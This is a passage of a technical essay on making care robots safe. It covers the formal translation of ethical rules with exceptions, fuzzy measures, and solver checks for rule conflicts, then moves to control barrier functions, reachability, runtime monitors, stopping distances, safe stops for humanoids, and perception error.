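The "when" clause names the event that triggers the rule and can include a condition on the measures. The "then" clause gives the response, and writers can add a deadline, such as "within 30 minutes". Each "unless" clause is a defeater, which cancels the response and may replace it with another. "Defeater" has a narrower meaning in defeasible logic, an older logic for rules with exceptions. As *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) describes it, a defeater there only blocks a contrary conclusion and never supplies a response of its own. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which applies SLEEC rules while the robot is running, notes that they govern how a system responds to particular conditions and do not set its overall objectives.

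To translate the rule, engineers have to decide what "unless" means. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "$p$ unless $q$" as "if not $q$, then $p$", which is logically the same as the inclusive "or", $p \lor q$. They reject the reading "$p$ exactly when not $q$". Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which seems to imply that she misses the meeting if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add without contradiction that she may then attend remotely.

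Quine's reading of "unless" as "or" works for a rule with one exception but not for a rule with two. Let $o$ mean that the robot opens the curtains, $u$ that the resident is undressed and $h$ that she is highly distressed. If every "unless" is an "or", the rule becomes $o \lor u \lor h$. If each exception attaches separately to the main response, it becomes $(o \lor u) \land (o \lor h)$. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object that these two formulas are not equivalent. Working through the four cases after a request shows that neither matches the rule. "Nothing" means that the formula is true whatever the robot does.

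| The resident is | The rule requires | $o \lor u \lor h$ requires | $(o \lor u) \land (o \lor h)$ requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| dressed and calm | open | open | open |
| dressed and highly distressed | open | nothing | open |
| undressed and calm | keep closed | nothing | open |
| undressed and highly distressed | open | nothing | nothing |

The last formula even requires the robot to open the curtains when the woman is calm and undressed. The problem is that the order of the parts doesn't affect the meaning of "or", but it matters here because the distress clause is an exception to an exception. Assadi and Inverardi fix this by replacing "unless" with an explicit order: if the resident is dressed, open the curtains; else, if she is not highly distressed, keep them closed; else, open them. This rule gives the right answer in all four rows.

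So does the formula that Troquard and colleagues finally arrive at, because they treat "unless ... in which case ..." as a single construction with two halves. One half covers what happens if the exception is false and the other what happens if it is true. With $a$ for the request, $n$ for a duty to keep the curtains closed, $s$ for a duty to explain and $o$ now for a duty to open them, the rule is

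$$(a \land \neg u \to o) \land (a \land u \land \neg h \to n \land s) \land (a \land u \land h \to o).$$

The objection therefore applies to a bare "unless" and not to this final translation. Writing the order out can also introduce an error, because the chain of conditions has to start with "if she is dressed". If an engineer starts it with the trigger, "if she asks", the robot opens the curtains on every request and never checks the exceptions.

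Exceptions can also be sensibly ordered in more than one way. In the formula above, distress matters only if the resident is undressed. Calinescu and colleagues instead let the last true exception override everything written before it. Both orders give the same result for the curtain rule. But if the last clause told the robot to open the curtains halfway, a dressed and distressed resident would get them fully open under the formula above and half open under Calinescu and colleagues' order. Her family would need to know which order the software uses before they could agree to the rule.

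### Degrees of "dressed" and "distressed"

The rule still depends on two vague words. Assadi and Inverardi treat them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. The value measures how well a word fits, not how likely the statement is. For example, in winter the resident is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress would leave her fully dressed.

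The resident defines "dressed" by giving each kind of garment a score and setting a threshold. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.8, a dress scores 1, a nightgown 0.8, a skirt 0.5 and a T-shirt 0.4. A skirt and a T-shirt add up to 0.9, so a resident wearing both counts as dressed. A hat (0.11) and one sock (0.12) add up to only 0.23, so a resident wearing just those does not. Another resident could score the nightgown lower, and the robot would then keep her curtains closed until she had changed out of it.

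"Highly distressed" takes more work. The program reads the resident's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature and works out how far each counts as, say, medium or high. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate of 120 is simply medium, while 170 is partly medium and partly high. A set of fuzzy rules then links each combination of readings to a distress level $D_i$, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. Each rule gets a weight $w_i$ equal to its worst-matching condition, and the overall score is the weighted average

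$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i D_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose only two rules match, one for medium distress with weight 0.55 and one for high distress with weight 0.45. The score is $0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.635$. Assadi and Inverardi's example has the same score, and the robot opens the curtains because the score exceeds their threshold of 0.6.

Fuzzy values let designers combine several weak signs of distress and adjust the result for one person, and every number can be inspected. A sharp threshold remains, since 0.59 and 0.61 still lead to opposite actions, and using fuzzy values does not establish that the threshold is in the right place. The halfway point between medium and high is 0.65, so in the calculation above the curtains open even though the rule for medium distress matched better. Assadi and Inverardi give a worked illustration but report no trial with people. The care-flat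 robot also cannot measure blood pressure, and a fast pulse may only mean that the resident has just walked to the window.

### Faults in a set of rules

Rules that are sensible individually can fail as a set. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define the main faults by which traces the rules allow. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas all true, can then check for each fault.

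| Fault | Meaning | Question for the solver | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever a certain rule applies, the robot must break some rule | Is there a trace in which the rule applies and the robot obeys all the rules? | No |
| Situational conflict | The same happens, but only in particular situations | Can the robot reach a moment when a rule applies but other rules block its response? | Yes |
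| Redundancy | Removing a rule permits nothing new | Is there a trace in which the robot breaks this rule and obeys all the others? | No |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something unwanted | Is there a trace that obeys the rules and contains the unwanted behaviour? | Yes |
| Over-restriction | The rules exclude something the robot is there to do | Is there a trace that obeys the rules and contains the wanted behaviour? | No |

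A bare "unless" easily leads to insufficiency. "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless she is undressed" imposes no duty when she is undressed, so a robot that opens them anyway breaks no rule. Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restriction with a robot that must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never keep the patient company for half an hour.

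Conflicts often come from timing. Calinescu and colleagues give two rules for ALMI, the home-assistance robot. After a smoke alarm it must call emergency support within two minutes. After a fall, if the person does not assent to a call, it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the resident falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the alarm sounds at minute $s$. The robot has to call between minutes $s$ and $s + 2$, but may not call before minute 4 has passed. It can obey both rules only if

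$$s + 2 > 4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > 2.$$

If the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, the robot has no permitted time to call. For example, if it sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3, but the ban is still in force then.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This resolves the conflict whenever the alarm follows the fall, because the two-minute window for calling outlasts the one-minute ban. But suppose the alarm comes first and the robot has not called 90 seconds later, when the resident falls and refuses help. The robot then has 30 seconds left to call but is banned from calling for the next 60. It could avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, or the designers could give the fire rule priority, as Calinescu and colleagues do when describing the robot in operation.

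A solver can find such cases without people having to think of them first. Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, turns each event into an object with a time and each rule into a constraint on those times. If no set of times satisfies the constraints, the solver proves this, and the tool uses the proof to find and highlight the clauses responsible. If a set of times does exist, it forms a readable trace of what went wrong. Situational conflicts are the hardest to find, because the solver has to show that every way of continuing from some moment breaks a rule. The tool therefore looks only for moments when one rule directly blocks another's response. The conflicts it reports are real, but it can miss some that arise through a longer chain of rules.

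The other method that Calinescu and colleagues describe uses process algebra, a notation for systems as processes that interact through shared events. A translator turns each SLEEC rule into a process in a language called tock-CSP, in which the event "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker then explores everything that two rules allow together and reports whether they conflict or one makes the other redundant. The same notation can describe the robot's controller, which later helps verify that the robot follows the rules. However, checking rules in pairs misses faults that involve three rules. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a dressed resident asks the robot to open the curtains. One rule requires the robot to signal immediately, another to open them within 20 minutes of the signal, and a third to open them within 30 minutes of the request. The third rule is redundant, but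 only because of the other two together.

### What LEGOS-SLEEC found

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including a robot called ALMI that helps people dress, a forest-protection agent and a hospital triage system. Teams drawn from an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool then checked each system's rules in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. It found no vacuous conflicts, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the manual review. It did find 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency that the teams accepted as genuine. The teams dismissed another six warnings of insufficiency as spurious.

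These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 for what appears to be the same set of 233 rules, so the total is uncertain. The people who wrote the rules had reviewed them without finding the situational conflicts, probably because each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its system. More than half of the faults were gaps, and the most common repair was to add a rule. Gaps are hard to spot by rereading the existing rules. The tool can find a gap, but only if somebody has first described the unwanted behaviour to look for.

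The people who wrote the rules were also co-authors of the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the method's developers. The study had no control group. Kolyakov and colleagues later tested clearer diagnoses with four people, who all resolved faults faster than with the old version. However, each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also had auto-completion, so the experiment does not show how much the clearer diagnoses helped.

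### Deontic logic

Temporal logic separates traces that obey a rule from those that don't, but it can't express that the robot *ought* to obey. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that if engineers use "always" to mean "it is obligatory that", breaking a rule becomes logically impossible. In temporal logic, whatever is always true is true now, so if keeping the curtains closed were obligatory, they would be closed. Adding the fact that the robot has broken a rule produces a contradiction, from which anything follows, including any advice about what the robot should do next.

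Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, use its standard version, which we can write with $O$ for "it is obligatory that" and $P$ for "it is permitted that". An action is permitted if refraining from it is not obligatory, and whatever is obligatory is also permitted:

$$P\,p \equiv \neg O\,\neg p, \qquad O\,p \to P\,p.$$

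In standard deontic logic, an action and its opposite therefore cannot both be obligatory. But the translation of the curtain rule used separate symbols for the duty to open the curtains and the duty to keep them closed, so a program would accept both at once unless an engineer added a formula to exclude this.

Furbach and colleagues applied this logic to an imaginary hospital in which one robot can end a patient's life support and another can delay pain relief. They wrote four ethical codes and used a theorem prover to check which of them guaranteed the best outcome. The prover confirmed in about 2.6 seconds that a code forbidding both actions did, and none of the others passed. But the researchers had ranked the four possible outcomes themselves, and the proof assumed that ranking.

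Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a richer system, the philosopher John Horty's Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which also represents what an agent can do and what it brings about. It models the future as a branching tree. Each complete path through the tree, called a history, has a value, and each action leaves some histories possible and rules out the rest. An agent "sees to it that" $A$ if $A$ is true in every history its action leaves possible. One action dominates another if it is better whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if nothing dominates it. The agent $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $A$ if every optimal action guarantees $A$:

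$$\odot[\alpha\ \text{cstit}: A] \quad \text{if and only if} \quad K \subseteq |A| \ \text{ for every optimal action } K,$$

where $K$ is the set of histories an action leaves possible, $|A|$ is the set of histories in which $A$ is true, and "cstit" stands for "sees to it that".

This system can work out what an agent should do after it has broken an obligation. In one of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's examples, a car ought to stay behind a slower vehicle because overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, the values of the remaining histories imply a new obligation to return to its lane within two time steps. SLEEC rules can also use the word "otherwise" to say what should happen after a failure, but the writer has to foresee the failure and supply the backup.

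### Testing a published set of driving rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division that is supposed to eliminate accidents if every car follows it. They formalised four of its six rules and left out two that were too vague, including one about being careful where visibility is limited. The rules they formalised also needed revision.

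A car cannot obey the rule "do not hit someone from behind" when a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of its own, so the rule gives engineers nothing to design for in that situation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace it with a duty not to bring about such a collision deliberately, where "deliberately" implies that the car could have done otherwise. A rule against spilling tea would need the same change, since a robot cannot prevent a spill after someone has knocked the cup from its gripper.

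Another rule is that right of way "is given, not taken". A natural formalisation, that a car ought either not to proceed or to have everyone else's permission, has two flaws. If the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, the formalisation implies that it has a duty to make everyone else yield, which is absurd. It also doesn't require anyone to be given priority, so all the cars could obey it by standing still. The revised version forbids each car to proceed without right of way and makes the group responsible for granting it to someone.

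The most serious criticism concerns accidents between other cars, for which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not hold a car responsible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that a car may decline to refrain from facilitating such an accident. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so the rules would allow a car to facilitate accidents between others. This conclusion is limited, because in this logic a car sees to an accident only if its action leads to one in every history that remains possible. Repeated braking may well make a pile-up behind more likely, but it seldom guarantees one, and the formalisation cannot express the increased likelihood. The criticism still shows that the rules leave out a kind of harm that ordinary drivers would recognise.

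### Consistent rules that are wrong

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found these problems by comparing what the rules implied with what they thought a car should do. No consistency check could have replaced that judgement. Without its two exceptions, for example, the curtain rule becomes "open the curtains whenever she asks", which is free of conflict and easy to obey. A solver will detect a problem with it only if someone has listed exposing the resident as a concern.

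Even the complete rule may be wrong. It has the robot open the curtains for an undressed woman who is highly distressed, on the assumption that refusing her would do more harm than exposing her. That may be true of someone who panics in closed rooms but false for a confused resident who would be mortified an hour later. The formula is consistent in both cases, so the designers can only find out which applies by asking the woman, preferably on a calm day, and the people who know her.

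## Proving that the robot's motion stays safe

Unlike the curtain rule, keeping the robot's base off the woman's feet doesn't depend on judging whether she is distressed. The robot measures its distance from her feet many times a second, so the designers can set a minimum distance and prove that the robot never gets closer, whatever its main controller proposes. For now, we assume that the measured distance is correct.

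### Safe sets and barrier functions

A robot's state is the list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that determines what its next command will do. Designers describe the safe set with a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \geq 0\}.$$

If the base should keep at least half a metre from the nearest person and $d$ is the distance in metres, then $h = d - 0.5$.

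The tutorial *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls a system safe if this set is forward invariant, which means that a run that starts in the set never leaves it. The designers need a condition on how fast $h$ changes, because checking only that the robot is in the set now would pass a base that is 0.51 metres from the resident, moving at full speed and about to leave the set. Nagumo's theorem, which *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) uses, requires only that $h$ not be falling at the edge of the set, where $h = 0$. A robot that obeyed only this condition could approach the edge at high speed and would then have to stop instantly.

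A control barrier function spreads the braking out, because its condition applies everywhere:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -a\,h,$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. At the edge this is Nagumo's condition. Inside the set $h$ may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it gets smaller. The proof that this works is short. Multiplying by $e^{at}$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{at}\right) = \left(\frac{dh}{dt} + a\,h\right)e^{at} \geq 0,$$

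so $h\,e^{at}$ never decreases, and therefore $h(t) \geq h(0)\,e^{-at}$. If $h$ is not negative at the start, it never becomes negative.

The safety filter enforces this condition on every command. Engineers usually model a robot's motion as $\dot{x} = f(x) + B(x)\,u$, where $f$ is what the state does by itself and $B(x)\,u$ is the effect of the command $u$. If the main controller proposes $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) solves

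$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + B(x)\,u\big) \geq -a\,h(x).$$

The left side of the constraint is $dh/dt$. The filter chooses the admissible command closest to the proposed one, so it passes an admissible proposal on unchanged. The safety proof requires no proof about the main controller, so the same filter can also be used with a neural network. The proof does require the filter's output to vary smoothly with the state, and *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which it does.

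### Approaching someone who stands still

Suppose the designers want to raise the top speed of the care-flat robot from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second. The resident is standing still and the base rolls straight towards her at speed $v$. The distance shrinks at the rate $v$, so $dh/dt = -v$ and the condition becomes

$$v \leq a\,(d - 0.5).$$

With $a = 2$ per second and $d = 0.8$ metres, the filter caps the approach speed at $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ metres per second. It reduces a proposed speed of 1.0 metres per second to 0.6 and leaves a proposed 0.4 unchanged. The cap falls to 0.2 metres per second at a distance of 0.6 metres, and to zero at 0.5 metres. A base that always moves at the cap covers 26 of the 30 centimetres between 0.8 and 0.5 metres in the first second, but never reaches 0.5 metres.

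The designers choose the constant $a$. With $a = 2$, the filter starts to slow a base travelling at 1.0 metre per second when it is 1.0 metre away. With $a = 0.5$, it starts at 2.5 metres, which would make a small flat nearly impassable. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes an equivalent rule for a robot that acts in discrete steps, where each step may use up at most a fraction $s$ of the remaining margin. Setting $s = 1$ lets the robot use up the whole margin in one step, while a value near zero makes the filter intervene early and gently.

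There is a mistake in this calculation, because it treats speed as something the motors can set instantly. The cap falls as the base advances, and following it requires a deceleration of $a\,v$, which is 2 metres per second squared at top speed. The robot's brakes manage 1. The remedy is to include the braking distance in the function:

$$h = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the maximum braking. The command is now an acceleration. Under full braking, the braking distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the resident, so $h$ stays constant and the robot always has an admissible command. At 0.8 metres, the new safe set contains only speeds up to about 0.77 metres per second. This function was easy to find because the base moves in a straight line with one brake. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* warns that deriving one by hand is generally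 difficult.

A safety filter can also prevent a robot from reaching its goal. If the resident sits down in the hallway between the robot and the kitchen, the main controller keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps reducing the command to zero. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such cases. Even if the main controller alone would reach its goal from any starting point, the filtered robot may stop in the wrong place, go round in circles or move ever farther away. The safety proof remains valid in all three cases, so another part of the controller has to detect the lack of progress and try a different route.

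### When the person walks towards the robot

Go back to the simpler model, in which speed is the command, and let the person approach at speed $w$. The distance now shrinks at the rate $v + w$, and the condition becomes

$$v \leq a\,(d - 0.5) - w.$$

If the resident approaches with her walking frame at 0.4 metres per second and is 0.8 metres away, the cap falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If the plumber strides towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the cap is $-1.0$, so the robot has to reverse at 1.0 metre per second. Suppose that it can reverse at no more than 0.3, because its camera and arm face forwards. An admissible command then exists only if

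$$w \leq a\,(d - 0.5) + 0.3,$$

which at 0.8 metres means a person walking at 0.9 metres per second or less. For the plumber, the filter's optimisation has no solution.

No value of $a$ makes $d - 0.5$ a control barrier function for someone who walks faster than the robot can retreat. Raising $a$ to 5 would make retreating from the plumber at 0.8 metres feasible, but at half a metre the term with $a$ is zero, and the robot has to reverse as fast as the person walks. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for this problem in robots with linear models. The tests identify where an admissible command exists and which conflicts between safety and the motors' limits remain whatever constant the designers choose.

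Small unexpected movements weaken the guarantee less. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions* shows that under a disturbance the robot stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one. For example, if the resident sways towards the robot at up to 0.1 metres per second while the filter assumes she is still, then $dh/dt \geq -2h - 0.1$. This keeps $h$ from falling below $-0.05$, so the distance never drops below 0.45 metres. Designers who need the full half metre can set the filter to 0.55 metres.

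The designers can't guarantee that the robot and the plumber will never collide, because he can always walk toward it. They have to prove a weaker property, that the base comes to rest before he reaches it. He may still walk into the stationary robot, but it never hits him while it is moving.

### Computing the safe set

Designers can use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the largest possible safe set instead of guessing $h$ and checking it. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) defines a reachable set as all the states from which some control can bring the system to a target despite the worst disturbance. If the target is a danger, designers instead look for the states from which the worst disturbance can force the robot into danger whatever it does. The robot is safe in all other states if it responds correctly.

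The computation starts with a function $l(x)$ that is positive only outside the danger. The score of a run is the lowest value of $l$ along it. The robot's commands aim to make this score as high as possible, and the computation assumes that the person moves so as to make it as low as possible:

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{robot}}\ \min_{\text{person}}\ \min_{t}\ l(x(t)).$$

If $V(x) > 0$, the robot can stay out of danger from $x$. For the braking base and a resident who stands still, with $l = d - 0.5$, the answer is

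$$V = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which is the function the designers found by hand. At 0.8 metres and 1.0 metre per second it equals $-0.2$. The base is still 30 centimetres outside the forbidden zone, but it can no longer avoid entering it.

The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the guarantee covers every disturbance within stated bounds. It therefore does not cover a plumber who moves faster than the designers assumed. The main drawback is the amount of computation and memory required. The standard method calculates $V$ at every point of a grid over the states. With 100 grid values per variable, $n$ variables need $100^n$ points. The braking base has two variables and needs 10,000 points. Five variables need ten billion, or about 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical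 limit at about this size. A base that can turn has a position in two dimensions, a heading and two speeds, and one walking person adds two positions and two speeds. That makes nine variables and $10^{18}$ points, not counting the arm.

Chen and Tomlin reduce the computation without losing accuracy when a system splits into parts that do not affect one another. Two separate groups of three variables need two million grid points instead of a trillion. The care-flat robot does not split this way, because braking the base jolts the arm. DeepReach instead trains a neural network to approximate $V$. The approximation can be positive where the true value is negative, so designers need separate evidence of how large the errors are.

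### Monitor, switch and fallback

Runtime assurance is useful when the main controller is too complicated to verify. It combines a monitor that tracks the robot's state, a simple fallback behaviour, and a rule for switching to it. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) calls runtime monitoring the most lightweight way to bring formal methods into a design, because it leaves the rest of the design unchanged. Good controllers need runtime assurance too. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) notes that surroundings are unpredictable, sensing is imperfect, and small deviations can build up into unacceptable outcomes.

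The switching rule has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the robot safe. Before each step, the monitor computes every state the proposed command could lead to. If all of them are in $\mathcal{F}$, the command goes ahead, and otherwise the fallback takes over. A robot that starts in $\mathcal{F}$ therefore never leaves it, and the proof involves only the monitor and the fallback. Suppose the fallback is full braking and the monitor checks ten times a second. At 1.0 metre per second the base needs 0.5 metres to stop and covers another 0.1 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch at 1.1 metres from the resident. The switch is simpler to verify than the filter, but it brakes hard when the filter would have slowed the base gradually.

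The nuclear inspection robot in *Safe-ROS* follows this pattern. Its main controller is an ordinary navigation program, and its monitor requests a stop when the laser scanner detects something within 5 centimetres. An "orchestrator" program between the navigation program and the wheels replaces every command with zero velocity while a stop request is active, and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. The researchers proved this behaviour for a model of the orchestrator in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but not for the Python program that runs on the robot.

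They also checked the monitor itself. The requirement was that the robot stop "immediately", but their model checker cannot express deadlines, so they verified

$$G(\text{tooClose} \to F\,\text{stopped}),$$

which says only that it stops eventually. Moreover, both terms refer to the monitor's beliefs, and the monitor adds the belief "stopped" by itself as soon as it has requested the stop. The property would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

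The missing deadline matters. A base that reacts and brakes like the care-flat robot's can stop within 5 centimetres only from speeds up to

$$0.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{2} \leq 0.05, \quad \text{that is,} \quad v \leq 0.17 \text{ metres per second.}$$

At 0.5 metres per second, the robot would hit the obstacle before stopping, and the verified property would still be true. Tests supply some of the evidence that the proof lacks. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. In simulation, the monitor intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation program. However, the monitor and the navigation program shared a scanner and a computer, so both would miss a glass door that the scanner failed to detect. The researchers hope to separate the two programs.

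### How much distance a stop needs

The base can come to rest before the plumber arrives only if it starts braking early enough. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, calls the gap it needs the protective separation distance. In simplified notation,

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + D_s + A.$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the reaction time before braking begins, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $D_s$ is the distance it covers while stopping. The allowances $A$ cover how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and the possible error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

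Suppose the designers fit stronger brakes, which stop the base from 1.0 metre per second in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the allowances total 0.32 metres. The table gives each contribution in metres for two reaction times.

| Contribution | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 |
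| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Robot braking | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Allowances | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| **Separation distance** | **1.21** | **2.25** |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, so a robot with a slow program for recognising people must stay farther away from them. Stronger brakes shorten this distance but may spill the tea. With the original brakes, which need one second to stop the base from this speed, the distance is 2.68 metres even with the faster reaction.

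The original, slower robot needs 0.225 metres to stop before hitting a wall. With the same allowances, it needs about 1.67 metres to avoid hitting a walking person, and two thirds of that is the person's own movement. Few hallways have that much room, so a robot that kept this distance would stop whenever anyone passed. In a flat, the designers will therefore also need to make contact harmless.

The walking speed is an operating assumption. ISO 13855 fixes it at 1.6 metres per second, and the speed of a reaching hand at 2.0, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026). A child running to greet the robot could easily exceed both. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that people operate a machine less cautiously as they get used to it, for example by cutting corners or steering closer to obstacles. If the resident's habits around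 the robot change similarly, measurements from its first week in the flat may not stay valid.

The formula is now in a different standard. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring. ISO (2025) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as a companion document. ISO's description of the scope of ISO 10218-2 sets apart places to which "the public or non-working adults have access", and the resident is a non-working adult in her own home. The designers can use the formula, but they can't claim that following it makes the robot compliant.

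### Robots that fall when the power goes

All these calculations, like machine safety standards, assume that a stopped robot is harmless. The simplest emergency stop, Stop Category 0, removes the power, which would make a walking humanoid fall. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap", because the robot's safe state is a balanced stance that its software must actively maintain.

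Researchers built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find where the standard methods stop working. A light curtain detects anyone who enters, and a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. Engineers can assess both with established methods. In a comparable system for ordinary machines, the final component is a pair of switches that cut the power. Their calculated rate is $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 79,000 years. In the humanoid cell, the final component is the program that brings the robot to a balanced halt, and nobody has established its failure rate.

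Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with the robot in four ways, three times each, and every time it came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but at the 95 per cent confidence level they are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in five. Making the robot halt faster is difficult because braking too hard can topple it, and if the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to put it down. The mechanical stop alone takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and designers have to use the worst case when they calculate the separation distance. Ding and colleagues put the worst total response at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.76 metres. If the radio link used its full permitted delay of 192 milliseconds, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

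Other researchers try to predict whether a stop will succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the power cut with a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stance with both feet on the ground. A state is "safe-stoppable" if this fallback succeeds from it with at least a chosen probability. Computing these states exactly is impractical for a humanoid, so they simulate stops from many states, concentrating on borderline ones, and train a neural network to predict the result. When the predicted probability falls below the threshold, the monitor starts the fallback automatically. This has the structure of runtime assurance, but the set $\mathcal{F}$ is a learned estimate for one known task and environment. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this monitor, accept that it provides confidence but not a certifiable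 guarantee.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of giving up on staying upright. Two learned estimators predict whether the robot can still stop upright. If both predict for five consecutive readings that it can, the robot tries to stop. Otherwise, its joints go into a damped mode and it sinks to the floor. In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states that it had not seen in training, taken from recordings of human movement.

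The decision rule is cautious enough to prevent most failed stops, but it makes the robot go down more often. In a test with 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall. The rule wrongly approved only 31 of these, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. A robot that always tried to stop would have fallen 797 times, while one that followed the rule would have gone down 2,288 times, mostly in damped falls. The rule therefore makes the robot safer only if a damped fall is much less dangerous than a failed stop, and Long and colleagues did not measure the harm from either. Their 150 trials on a real G1 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers did not record the robot's posture and inferred each fall from the estimators' own readings. They also note that their method does not consider whether a robot that cannot stop now could do so after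 continuing for a moment.

While ISO prepares a standard for humanoid robots, manufacturers are trying mechanical ways to make falls less dangerous. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner, so it has less far to fall. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes an 80-kilogram humanoid from Neura Robotics that, according to the company's founder, tries to recover its balance after a fault and otherwise collapses onto itself. Collapsing this way is safer than toppling outwards, except for a child at the robot's feet.

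The care-flat robot avoids most of this problem because it has wheels. Its gripper has a small version of it, because if the gripper needs power to stay closed, an emergency stop will make it drop the tea.

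## Keeping the proof valid when perception is uncertain

The speed caps that protect the resident depend on her true distance from the robot, but the robot has only an estimate. Suppose she is 0.65 metres away and the camera estimates 0.8. The filter then allows the base to move at 0.6 metres per second, although the cap for her true distance is 0.3. If the camera keeps overestimating by the same amount, the base creeps to an estimated 0.5 metres from her, which is really 0.35, and the robot's log would contain no departure from the safe set.

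Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, produced this failure on real hardware. They drove a modified Segway at 1 metre per second towards a wall of boxes, using a camera to estimate its position and a barrier filter to stop it before a fixed line. The estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway crossed it 6.7 seconds into the run.

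### Adding the error to the margin

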